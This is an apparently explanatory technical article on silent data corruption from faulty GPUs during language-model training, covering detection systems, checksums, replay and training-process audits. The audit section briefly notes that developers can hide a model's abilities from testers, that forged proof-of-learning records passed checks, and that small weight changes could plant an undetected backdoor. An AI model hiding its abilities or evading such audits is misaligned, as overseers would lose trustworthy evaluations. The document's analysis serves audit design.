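OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem while training GPT-4.5. In a video about the project, quoted by Lockwood, they describe a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary that quotes the video, the team had voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer, a bug in PyTorch's summation code, had received the fewest votes.

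OpenAI mostly used kernels written in the Triton language and fell back on PyTorch for less important operations. One of these operations triggered the bug by following a path through PyTorch's code that few other users would reach. Fixing the bug also resolved several other problems that had seemed unrelated. Engineers who assumed a separate cause for each symptom could easily have blamed some of them on hardware.

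The best way to distinguish a race condition from a defective chip is to move the job to different machines. A defective chip causes errors only in jobs that use it, while a race condition can occur on any machine that runs the code. Timing differences may make the race more common on some machines.

### Why the loss is a poor alarm

Engineers can investigate a fault only if they notice it, and faults often don't show in the loss. Zheng and colleagues found that 25% of the defective GPUs in ByteDance's records could be found by monitoring the loss and gradient norm. That is not far from the 17% of AEGIS incidents that caused a visible failure.

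The researchers also deliberately altered numbers during training. Monitoring the loss detected 16% of these injected faults, on average 127 steps after they occurred. Monitoring the gradient norm detected 17%, on average after 109 steps.

A checkpoint saved during such a delay can be corrupted. Wan and colleagues mention 100 steps as a typical interval between checkpoints, so if an error goes undetected for 127 steps, the program will have saved at least one checkpoint in that time.

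Real faults show a similar delay. Zheng and colleagues recorded the values inside a model running on defective GPUs and found errors in them well before the loss changed.

ByteRobust, the system that Wan and colleagues built to manage failures at ByteDance, treats a fivefold rise in the loss or gradient norm as a warning sign. In the incident on about 10,000 GPUs that Lei and colleagues plot, the loss varied by only about 4%. A threshold low enough to catch that change would also flag many ordinary spikes.

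### Why closer inspection can hide a fault

Checking the numbers inside the model would avoid the long delay, but it adds running time. Zheng and colleagues measured how much time checksums add at three levels of detail. More detailed checksums had higher coverage scores but added more time.

| Where the program computes checksums | Extra running time | Coverage | What a mismatch can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
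| When chips exchange data | 4.3% | 5.65% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | 22.6% | The GPU and, partly, the kernel |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | 73.8% | The GPU, the kernel and the wrong block of numbers |

At the finest level, an hour of training takes nearly eight hours. If the fault is intermittent and engineers have to repeat the work many times, a search that would have taken hours takes days.

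Detailed recording can also suppress the errors it is meant to catch, as happened on two of ByteDance's defective GPUs. A weakened circuit might fail only when several demanding operations run in quick succession. Pausing after each operation to copy its results separates those operations and reduces how much arithmetic the chip does per second. The chip may then run cooler and its supply voltage may be steadier, giving a slow signal enough time to arrive.

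Recording can hide race conditions for a related reason. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, engineers could not reproduce four of 20 bugs when they used a version of the tool that made the GPUs wait for one another at each check. The normal version avoids most of this waiting by computing its fingerprints on the GPU and saving them in the background.

A chip that passes a heavily instrumented test may therefore still be faulty. ByteDance's fault-tracing systems try to keep reruns as close as possible to the original job.

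### ByteRobust: searching by groups

ByteRobust checks for simpler causes before it looks for silent corruption. When the loss becomes NaN, it first runs the vendor's GPU diagnostics and a network test. If these find nothing, each machine performs one training step on a small reference model with fixed weights and data, and ByteRobust removes any machine whose result differs by even one bit. It then restarts the job in case the problem was temporary, and after that undoes recent code changes. If training still fails, it searches for the bad machine by repeating the job on groups of machines.

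Wan and colleagues illustrate the search with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group runs a smaller version of the job. Suppose the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second round, ByteRobust groups together machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, machine 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both failed groups.

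In general, with n groups of m machines each, machine x belongs to group ⌊x/m⌋ (x divided by m, rounded down) in the first round and to group x mod n in the second. If m is no larger than n, a first-round group and a second-round group share at most one machine, so two rounds are enough for any number of machines.

But the fault has to appear in both rounds. If it appears in 60% of replays, as in the ten-run case, both rounds will succeed only 36% of the time. At 10%, the figure falls to 1%. The method also assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical. Because ByteRobust uses fewer layers in the replay, it might miss a fault that depends on the exact calculations in the full model.

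Zheng and colleagues estimate how much computing it takes to diagnose a fault by repeating the job and watching for a visible change in the loss. If the fault causes such a change 1% of the time, the search takes 2.9% as much computing as the full training run. If it does so 0.01% of the time, the search takes nearly three times as much as the full run.

In 19 large ByteDance jobs, group replay resolved only 1.23% of failures, while restarting alone resolved 22.70%. Some of the failures resolved by restarting may have come from defective chips that happened to work afterward and stayed in the job.

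### SDCHunter: comparing two copies of the job

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, looks for differences in the computed numbers, so the loss doesn't have to spike again during the replay. It works only if training is deterministic.

It also uses the way large jobs divide a model. Pipeline parallelism splits each copy of the model into stages, with the first few layers on one set of chips, the next few on another, and so on. The chips already send their results from one stage to the next, so this transfer is a convenient point to check them.

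1. **Repeat the work.** After an alarm, SDCHunter reloads the latest checkpoint and divides the job's model copies into two equal halves. Both halves train on the same data. In a job with 64 copies, each of the 32 copies in one half has a counterpart in the other half that should produce exactly the same numbers.
2. **Compare hashes.** At each boundary between pipeline stages, the program computes a hash, a kind of checksum, of the numbers that it sends. It then compares the hashes from the two halves.
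3. **Remove the suspect group.** SDCHunter removes the machines that hold the copy with the wrong hash. The job restarts from the last verified checkpoint on the remaining machines.
4. **Find the GPU.** Away from the main job, the suspect group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong. SDCHunter compares all their intermediate results, layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the kernel that made the error and the GPU it ran on.
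5. **Confirm the fault.** Engineers run hardware diagnostics on that GPU. If it passes, they repeat the recorded work until they can reproduce the error reliably.

The first mismatch matters because an error in one copy spreads to the others in its half when they average their gradients. The error then changes the weights of all of them, and every later hash in that half may differ from its counterpart.

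Two conflicting hashes don't show which one is wrong, so if there is no majority, SDCHunter repeats the work on a third set of machines that engineers believe to be healthy. The method assumes that at least one replica is healthy during the search. It can identify several faulty groups at once unless they all produce the same wrong hash, which is very unlikely if their defects are independent. If they did, engineers would have to rely on machines already known to be good and on the vendor's diagnostics.

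The first comparison takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can resume within an hour. Finding the exact GPU takes less than another hour. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, SDCHunter slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9%. Computing hashes for every intermediate result slowed training by 71% to 591%, so SDCHunter does this only for the suspect group and its healthy reference.

SDCHunter's reported coverage is 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs at ByteDance and 91% of injected faults. The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because SDCHunter itself had identified the 40 GPUs in ByteDance's records. The injected faults are a better test, although they may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

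A short replay can also miss an intermittent fault. In the ten-run case, spikes occurred in six of ten runs over roughly 300 steps. If spikes were equally likely at every step, a 100-step replay would have about a 26% chance of containing one. The chance of detecting the fault is probably higher, since a hash can reveal errors too small to cause a spike.

SDCHunter also starts only after an alarm, such as a crash or an unusual loss, so a fault that triggers no alarm doesn't prompt a search. Zheng and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead of hashing enough to compute the hashes at every step.

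### Google's immediate replay

Google uses a lower threshold for starting a replay. According to its Gemini 2.5 report, repeating suspicious steps immediately let the company find intermittently faulty chips within a few minutes, a task that could take many hours in earlier large runs.

Most of these replays were false alarms, and Google repeated roughly 16 healthy steps for each corrupted one. Google could tolerate this because each replay was short and few steps needed one. ByteRobust's group search occupies the whole cluster, so ByteDance uses it only as a last resort.

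Immediately replaying a calculation on the same chips works well for an intermittent fault, because the two results are likely to differ. It would miss a chip that makes the same mistake both times, unless another chip repeats the calculation. As Zheng and colleagues point out, Google has not published the details of its system, so outsiders can't tell how it handles such faults.

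## How are wrong computations caught while training continues?

Systems such as SDCHunter start searching only after an alarm, and by then a wrong result may have affected the weights for many steps. To catch errors sooner, the training program has to check its arithmetic as it runs. The simplest way is to do every calculation twice, but this could nearly double the computation needed for training. Most methods instead use a smaller calculation whose result should agree with the original.

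### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication has a cheap check of this kind. Let 1 stand for a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. For any matrices A and B that can be multiplied,

(AB)1 = A(B1).

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The product AB is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The other route adds up the rows of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplies by A:

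1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50. The rows of the product add up to 41 and 101, but the other route still gives 41 and 93, so the second row contains an error of 8. A similar check on the columns gives 62 and 80 instead of 62 and 72, which places the error in the second column. The program can then subtract 8 from the number where the row and column meet.

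The check takes little computation because it never multiplies two full matrices. If A and B each have 4,096 rows and columns, computing AB takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The row check takes about 67 million, or 0.05% as many. The actual slowdown is larger because the chip also has to move data to and from memory.

A row check misses two errors in the same row that cancel out, such as +8 and −8. It also misses an error already in A or B, because both routes use the same wrong number. Altenbernd and colleagues add that non-linear operations, such as softmax, are hard or impossible to check this way.

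### Why the checksum failed on faulty nodes

Ma and colleagues added the row check to a model's linear layers, which multiply activations by weights, and trained the model on their defective nodes. The check often found errors on Node 14 but few or none on the others, although all 15 nodes had produced wrong gradients in an earlier experiment.

Rounding makes the check hard to use because the two routes round differently, so the check has to tolerate small mismatches. The usual tolerance is proportional to k × u, where k is the number of products in each sum and u is the format's relative rounding error. The formula behind this tolerance holds only when k × u is at most 0.01. For k = 4,096, k × u is about 0.0005 in the standard 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16. When the researchers tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes, so they trained in the 32-bit format instead.

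That change may have hidden some faults, because a defective chip can fail in one format and work correctly in another. Ma and colleagues suggest three other explanations. The errors may have been too small or too rare to exceed the tolerance, the extra work may have lowered the load on the chips and made errors less frequent, or many errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations are correct. ByteDance's records somewhat support the last one, since ordinary matrix multiplication produced the first detected error in only four of 23 defective GPUs.

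### Adding up the numbers before rounding

AEGIS, the detector that Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance, makes the checksum usable in bfloat16 training. A GPU's matrix units multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running totals in 32 bits, rounding each total to bfloat16 only when they write it to memory. AEGIS adds up the totals before this rounding, whereas an ordinary checksum adds them up afterward.

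Suppose a row of the product contains 4,096 numbers, some positive and some negative, all between 1 and 2 in size. Rounding to bfloat16 changes each number by up to 0.004 and typically changes the row's sum by about 0.14. A fault that changes one number by 0.1 would be indistinguishable from this rounding error in the sum. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in the sum is typically below 0.001, so the same fault is easy to detect.

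In *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) point out that the rounding removes 16 bits of each number, which no choice of tolerance can recover. Their checker works with an unmodified multiplication program, but that program has to write its results in 32 bits. They estimate that the extra memory traffic on an H100 GPU adds about 11% to the time of a multiplication with k = 4,096, and 3% with k = 14,336. AEGIS avoids most of this traffic by adding up the numbers on the chip, but this requires control over the multiplication program.

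Lei and colleagues tested 32-bit and bfloat16 checksums by adding errors of known size to calculations. When the errors were about as large as the normal 32-bit mismatch, the 32-bit checksum detected 98% of them and the bfloat16 checksum detected none. The bfloat16 checksum detected every error only when the errors were about 10,000 times as large, and it never located a fault in production.

### Quick checks first, confirmation later

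AEGIS runs a quick check right after an operation. If the result looks suspicious, AEGIS saves the data needed to repeat part of the operation, and training continues. It repeats that part later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

Such idle time is common in pipeline parallelism, because a GPU often waits for results from the stage before or after it. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each training step for checks that didn't fit into these gaps.

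GPU memory is scarce during training, so AEGIS saves as little as possible. When a layer multiplies activations by weights, the weights stay in memory, so AEGIS saves only the row of activations with the largest mismatch and the corresponding row of the result. For a weight gradient, the program may soon delete both inputs, so AEGIS saves one row, one column and the one entry of the result computed from them.

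AEGIS then repeats this small computation and reports a fault only if the bits of the two results differ. Because the software is deterministic, rounding can't cause a false report.

The tolerance for the first check changes during training because the normal mismatch depends on the size of the activations, which changes slowly. When a mismatch exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS raises the tolerance, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a period without suspicious results. This limits how many confirmations a GPU has to run.

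AEGIS also compares mismatches across the copies of the model. It issues a warning if one rank's mismatch is far larger than the 90th percentile for all ranks, for example a million times as large. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from the GPU that looked suspicious for a month but passed every offline test. Three others were probably false alarms, because they came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual numbers are common.

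### Comparing work that training already does twice

Storing every activation until the backward pass would take too much memory, so many training programs discard some activations and recompute them when needed. In deterministic training, the two results should be identical, so comparing them can reveal a wrong computation without any extra recomputation.

AEGIS uses the XOR operation to compute a short fingerprint of a result. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if an odd number of values in the result have a 1 in that position, so flipping any single bit in the result changes the fingerprint. AEGIS takes fingerprints only at the end of each repeated series of operations, because an error in an earlier operation normally changes the final result too.

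Comparing recomputed results with the originals needs no tolerance threshold and works for almost any operation, including normalization. It also caught the ByteDance memory fault that ECC had missed, because the recomputed activations no longer matched the originals.

Some errors leave the fingerprint unchanged. For example, if a fault flips the same bit in two numbers, the changes cancel out. This could happen because a single defect often affects several numbers in the same way. Xia and colleagues reduce the risk in their system by adding a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's position.

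Repeating a calculation on the same chip also can't reveal a mistake that the chip makes identically both times. All the incidents Lei and colleagues observed were irregular, meaning that the same work on the same GPU didn't always go wrong. But AEGIS is best at finding irregular faults, so its records may overstate their share of all faults.

### A check for attention

The check for attention uses the fact that each token's attention probabilities add up to 1. Let P be the matrix of probabilities, with one row per token, and let dO be the gradient that reaches the output of attention. The backward pass computes the gradient of the values as

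dV = PᵀdO.

Because every row of P adds up to 1, each column of dV must have the same sum as the corresponding column of dO.

Suppose there are two tokens and each has a single number as its value. The first token attends only to itself, while the second gives 40% of its attention to the first token and 60% to itself. Then P = [[1, 0], [0.4, 0.6]]. If dO = [2, 1], written as a list although it is a column,

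dV = [1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1] = [2.4, 0.6].

Both dO and dV add up to 3. If a fault changes the 0.6 in P to 0.9, dV becomes [2.4, 0.9], which adds up to 3.3, so the check catches the error. But the check misses errors that leave the sum of a row's probabilities unchanged. For example, if the second row of P becomes [0.1, 0.9], dV is [2.1, 0.9], which still adds up to 3.

Most errors inside attention do change that sum, because FlashAttention's backward pass recomputes the attention scores but turns them into probabilities using a total saved from the forward pass. If the scores are wrong in only one of the two passes, the probabilities no longer add up to 1. This one comparison therefore covers the scores, softmax and the multiplication that produces dV.

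If a query or key was already wrong before attention began, both passes use the same wrong number and the probabilities still add up to 1, so AEGIS depends on its other checks to catch the error. Errors of this kind did the most lasting damage in the experiments by Xia and colleagues.

The comparison also doesn't cover the later steps that compute the gradients of the queries and keys. Lei and colleagues note that training for LongCat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses additional recomputation to verify the backward pass of attention.

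### How AEGIS performed in production

AEGIS found 18 incidents at ByteDance, 12 by comparing repeated work and six through checksums and warnings. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure.

In a separate test, Lei and colleagues ran a training task ten times on each of eight machines with known faults. AEGIS detected all eight, while the vendor's diagnostics detected two. No single check in AEGIS found all eight. However, AEGIS had originally exposed at least one of these machines, and perhaps most of them, so the test provides little evidence about faults that AEGIS can't detect.

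The one faulty GPU that AEGIS is known to have missed made errors in operations outside the model's main Transformer layers, where AEGIS had no checks. Lei and colleagues say that covering these operations mainly requires adding a suitable check for each one.

### What sampling leaves unchecked

AEGIS ran its checksums on only a sample of the operations to keep the slowdown to 0.86%. Running the full set of checks on every operation slowed training by 2.35% on average in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Leaving out the column checks reduced the slowdown to 1.61%, but then AEGIS didn't fully cover the weight gradients.

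If AEGIS checked one multiplication in ten, it would miss a single wrong multiplication 90% of the time. But if a chip got 50 multiplications wrong, AEGIS would miss all of them only 0.5% of the time. Sampling can therefore find a persistently faulty chip after a delay, but most of the wrong numbers the chip produces in the meantime still reach the model.

The backward pass has the least protection. Training often repeats forward calculations, but it computes most gradients only once, so sampled checksums are the main way to detect errors in them. Yet faults in the backward pass did the most harm in the experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues. Lei and colleagues give the low sampling rate as one reason checksums found fewer incidents than comparisons of repeated work. Checking every multiplication might have revealed more faulty GPUs.

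### Checking for NaNs

The protection that takes the least computation is to check whether the loss has become NaN or infinite. If it has, the program skips the weight update. It may also halve the loss scale, a factor that keeps small gradients within the range of the number format.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated GPU defects with this check on and off. In FP16, when errors occurred in at least one step in 20, the check turned many crashes into brief spikes followed by recovery. It also reduced crashes in bfloat16.

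But many errors damage a model without producing a NaN. Some FP16 runs finished with perplexity about 600% above normal, and some bfloat16 runs finished with perplexity about 400% above normal. The check made such results less common, but extreme cases remained in FP16. In FP8, the runs that finished had perplexity within 1% of normal, so the check mainly prevented crashes there.

When Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers in nearly every step, Llama 3.2-1B ended with a loss 0.017 above normal, with or without the check. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers each time, the check kept training from breaking down, but the final loss was still 0.118 above normal.

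### Monitoring the size of weight updates

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. They divide the weights into groups, calculate the root mean square of the update in each group, and take the largest value, R. A sudden change in R often came just before a rise in the loss.

Let ΔR be the change in R since the previous step, μ the average change during warm-up, and ΔG the rise in the gradient norm. The program raises an alarm if

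ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG),

where α controls the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, if the gradient norm rises by 1, ΔR must be more than 20 times its usual size to trigger an alarm. If the norm rises by 100, ΔR needs to be only twice its usual size. An infinite or undefined norm always triggers an alarm.

The program then repeats the step. In 10,000-step experiments, this restored the final loss to its fault-free value for all three model sizes. Monitoring slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

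These experiments favoured the method, because the researchers injected faults into the two kernels where faults did the most harm, and switched the faults off while repeating the step. A real chip could fail again during the repeat. The method is also designed to ignore errors that barely affect the size of an update, so it won't prevent the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw on defective nodes while the loss remained normal.

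Xia and colleagues tested their own version of this method. When they corrupted ten numbers at a time, it removed only about 40% of the increase in final loss. It worked better against larger errors. When they corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, the final loss was only about 0.005 above normal.

Their version slowed training by 11% to 12%, much more than the 1% in the original study. The difference may be due to the amount of work in each step. Calculating the size of the update takes about the same time however much text the model processes, so it slows a short step by a larger percentage.

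### TrainSDC: different checks for different errors

Xia and colleagues' own system, TrainSDC, has three parts:

- **Repeat the queries and keys:** The program computes them twice and compares the fingerprints.
- **Watch for sudden growth:** At four layers, the program measures how much the running sum of layer outputs changes in size and compares the change across ranks. If one rank differs sharply from the others, the program repeats the step.
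- **Scale the loss:** The program multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass, which makes flipped exponent bits less harmful.

TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% for Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% for Qwen3-0.6B. It kept the final loss within 0.001 of normal for both models, even when the researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time. Without TrainSDC, that much corruption had made both training runs break down.

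TrainSDC missed many errors. When ten numbers were wrong, it detected 43% of the faults in Llama's forward pass and 41% in Qwen's. With 100,000 wrong numbers, it detected 86% in Llama's and 78% in Qwen's. It caught every error in the protected queries and keys, but missed many in the attention scores and probabilities.

For the smaller errors, most of the benefit came from scaling the loss. Scaling alone reduced the excess loss in Llama from 0.017 to 0.0003, while either of the other two parts alone left it at 0.014 or more. Scaling makes some errors less harmful but doesn't detect them, so a defective chip can stay in the job without anyone noticing.

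The best scaling factor can also change during training. Xia and colleagues examined 154 checkpoints of the open model Pythia-1B and found that 2^15 remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, after which 2^13 was better.

*ATTNChecker* (2024) describes a narrower method that uses checksums to protect attention from infinities, NaNs and extremely large numbers. Its tests injected such values while fine-tuning four small models, including BERT and GPT-2. In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, the method reduced the largest jump in Llama's loss from 0.123 to 0.037 when ten numbers were wrong. It didn't reduce the final excess loss, probably because it protects only attention.

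### Running everything twice

Checking every operation by repeating it removes the need to predict where errors are likely. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without doubling training time. When training already recomputes an activation, SpareTrain uses that result as the second copy. It runs the remaining duplicates when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 H200 GPUs. It covers far more of the calculation than AEGIS did in production, but its overhead is several times higher. On 10,000 GPUs, the same slowdown would be roughly equivalent to losing 300 to 1,200 of them.

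Running an entire calculation twice on the same chip still misses an error that occurs identically each time. Napolean and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their checker, which confirms errors by recomputing them on the same GPU. Catching such errors requires repeating the calculation on a different chip.

### Scanning on standby machines

Ma and colleagues propose adding one extra copy of the model to a data-parallel job. At each step, the extra copy trains on the same text as one of the regular copies, and the program compares their gradients. Because the two copies run on different hardware, the comparison can reveal a chip that always makes the same mistake.

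In a job with 1,000 copies, this would require only 0.1% more hardware, but each regular copy would be checked once every 1,000 steps on average. A chip that corrupts half of all steps would take about 2,000 steps to find, while one that corrupts one step in 100 would take about 100,000.

Google used a similar approach for Gemini, according to Ma and colleagues. It ran scanners on standby machines, which many large jobs already keep ready, and replayed calculations deterministically to isolate the incorrect ones.

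### Comparing the methods

Most of these methods have faced only injected faults, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

| Method | What it can detect | Extra running time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN check | Errors that make the loss NaN or infinite | Almost none | Injected faults |
| Update-size monitoring | Errors that suddenly change the size of weight updates | About 1% (Altenbernd and colleagues), 11–12% (Xia and colleagues) | Injected faults |
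| *ATTNChecker* | Extreme values in attention | 8–37% (Xia and colleagues) | Injected faults |
| TrainSDC | Errors in queries and keys, and large errors elsewhere in the forward pass | 1.7–6.8% | Injected faults |
| AEGIS | Errors in matrix multiplication, attention and recomputed activations | 0.86% with sampling | Real faults in production, plus injected faults |
| SpareTrain | Errors that differ between two runs of the same operation | 3–14% | Speed tests on up to 32 GPUs |
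| Standby scanners | Errors in the work they repeat, including errors that a chip always makes | Little, but needs extra machines | Google's use in training Gemini |

Ma and colleagues also tested the basic matrix checksum on real defective nodes, where it mostly failed. Success against injected faults is therefore not enough to show that a detection method works on defective hardware.

Napolean and colleagues found that tests with injected faults can overstate how well a method finds errors. Researchers often inject a fault by changing a number after the calculation has finished, and Napolean and colleagues' method located every error of this kind. When they instead flipped bits in the running total during a multiplication, the errors were often only 2% to 9% of the size of a typical number in the output. The method located only 55% of these errors until they adjusted it for smaller ones.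 *ATTNChecker* and TrainSDC were both tested by changing the results of operations, so their detection rates could be too high for the same reason.

### How far back must training go?

After finding a faulty chip, engineers remove it and return to a checkpoint from before its first error. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the first error occurs at step 10,040, and the alarm goes off at step 10,170. The checkpoint from step 10,100 already contains the error, so training has to restart from step 10,000 and repeat 170 steps.

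If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, returning to the last one before a fault means repeating an average of 50 steps, plus the steps run before the fault was detected. Monitoring the loss took an average of 127 steps to detect the injected faults at ByteDance, so engineers would have to repeat about 177 steps. An immediate alarm would reduce this to about 50. A program that catches the error before updating the weights needs to repeat only one step.

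These figures assume that engineers know when the first error occurred, but an alarm shows only that an error has already occurred. After AEGIS confirms a fault, the job returns to the previous checkpoint. This removes the error AEGIS found, but the same chip may have made earlier errors in operations AEGIS didn't sample. Ma and colleagues warn that corruption may affect training for an unknown period before a loss spike appears.

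If training is deterministic and the older checkpoints were kept, engineers can look for the first error by replaying the steps between checkpoints on healthy machines. They start each replay from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next. The earliest interval whose replay doesn't match contains the first error, and the checkpoint at its start is the last clean one. Different machines can replay different intervals at the same time, but together the replays take as much computation as the original training over that period.

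Going back to the last clean checkpoint isn't always worthwhile. If a chip caused ten faults over 5,000 steps, and each did as much harm as those in the longer experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, together they would set training back by 300 to 400 steps, far fewer than the 5,000 that would have to be repeated. A developer who cares only about the final loss might remove the chip and continue.

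A developer who wants the weights that a fault-free run would have produced has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the error, because later training doesn't undo the resulting drift in the weights. Restarting can also be worthwhile if the error left very large numbers in the optimizer's running averages, which recover slowly.

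## Could hardware faults undermine an audit of a training run?

A client, a regulator or a foreign government may want a training-process audit, which checks whether a model came from the data, code and training steps its developer declared. Tests of the finished model can't replace this audit, because developers can hide a model's abilities from testers or misreport its training data.

The most direct audit is to repeat part of the training. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and gives the auditor a hash of each one. Changing a checkpoint would change its hash, so the developer can't swap in different weights later. The auditor then chooses some segments between neighbouring checkpoints. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

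A single hardware error normally causes a mismatch in only one segment. If a chip makes an error between checkpoints 40 and 41, the weights at checkpoint 41 and all later checkpoints differ from those of a fault-free run. But the replay of the next segment starts from the recorded checkpoint 41, just as the original training did, so it reproduces the recorded checkpoint 42.

### Audits that accept small differences

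Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced a widely cited version of this audit. The developer records the weights at regular intervals, the training settings, and which data each step used. The auditor repeats a segment and accepts it if

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ,

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the replayed one, and δ is a tolerance for ordinary differences between hardware and software. To save computation, the auditor repeats only the segments with the largest weight changes, since a forged record is likely to contain sudden jumps.

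The researchers intended proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check the work of outside computers that help train one. They mention hardware failure as one way such a computer could go wrong. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* similarly lists defence against "accidental or malicious corruption" among the possible benefits of proof-of-learning. Rejecting a segment with a hardware error is the right result for a developer who wants to catch unreliable computers, but it is a false alarm for an auditor who wants to know whether the developer was honest.

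The tolerance is also a weakness. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) forged records that passed the check and took less computation to produce than real training. Tightening the tolerance blocks more forgeries but also rejects more honest work. The researchers argue that no one can set it optimally without a precise model of how noise affects training, which does not yet exist. Checking only the largest changes also lets a dishonest developer influence which segments the auditor repeats.

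Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to laws and treaties on AI. Chips would save snapshots of the weights at random times, and the developer must supply a training record that accounts for each snapshot. Inspectors then repeat segments of the run on a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. Shavit rules out repeating the whole run, both because of the cost and because hardware noise makes even identical sequences of updates gradually diverge.

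A tolerance can't solve every hardware problem in this design. The chip stores a hash of each snapshot and may use its own processors to compute it. If a defective chip gets even one bit of the hash wrong, the saved weights won't match it, and an auditor can't tell from the size of the mismatch how large the error was.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare the mismatch with the distance that the weights moved during the segment. If W₀ is the starting checkpoint, the reproduction error is

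‖W′ − W‖ / [½(‖W′ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)].

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05. The auditor still has to choose a limit, which involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating.

Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation and needs no retraining. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. So the auditor can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says was used just before it. In the experiments, the auditor needed only 1% of the data.

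The memorization test might help a developer whose chip made an error, because one bad step would probably not erase the signs of training on the declared data. But it can't rule out extra data, since the auditor doesn't know which additional text to test. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the test didn't detect it, but retraining the segment did. The researchers acknowledge that their methods can't detect small additions of data or very small changes to the weights, which could be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

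*OVIG* (2026) looks for a better tolerance by comparing gradients, instead of relying only on the distance between final weights, and by setting its limit from the differences that honest training produces on different hardware. The paper describes exact replay as difficult to use in training systems optimized for speed.

### Audits that require an exact match

An exact audit needs no tolerance because every honest run produces the same bits. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version, which assumes that training is deterministic. The developer stores hashes of the training information in a hash tree. Each hash combines the hashes below it, up to a single root hash that covers the whole record.

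Hash trees also make it easy to find where two runs first differ. If the root hashes match, the runs agree. If they don't, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint that differs.

It is difficult to make honest runs agree on different hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that does the calculations in a more precise number format and then rounds the results. This removes most, but not all, differences between GPU types. If one GPU computes 1.4999 and another 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers still gives 1 and 2. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

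The researchers used this method to fine-tune a small GPT-2 model and train an image model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and got identical results on each. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal. If the developer and auditor still disagree, a judge can repeat the disputed part of the training and penalize the developer for incorrect training or the auditor for a false alarm.

The rounding record wouldn't protect an honest developer from a hardware fault, because it corrects only tiny differences near a rounding boundary. A larger error would remain, and the judge would find that the developer had trained the model incorrectly. If the auditor's chip made the error instead, the auditor could face a penalty for a false alarm.

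*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the same job to several companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step where they disagree, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one company is honest. To make the results comparable, the software fixes the order of operations, which made training a Llama model with about a billion weights take 67% longer on one type of GPU. This version of the software guarantees matching results only for jobs that run on a single GPU.

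To find the disputed step in this procedure, each company reruns part of its job and records more checkpoints. If an intermittent fault caused an error in the original run, the chip would probably compute correctly during the rerun. The new record would then end with a different hash from the one the company originally submitted, and the company couldn't defend its result.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to fine-tuning and uses records of the loss and the size of weight updates to help choose which segments to repeat. The developer has to seal these records in advance so that it can't adjust them.

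The table compares how the main studies handle mismatches and hardware.

| Source | Handling of numerical differences | Treatment of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Accept differences below a set distance | Mention hardware failure as something the check should catch |
| Fang and colleagues | Show that the tolerance leaves room for forgery | Count GPUs among the sources of noise |
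| Shavit | Accepts small differences | Expects hardware noise to make repeated runs diverge |
| Choi and colleagues | Accept small differences relative to the distance trained | Treat hardware noise as unavoidable |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Require an exact match, with recorded rounding decisions | Remove differences between GPU types but don't discuss faulty chips separately |
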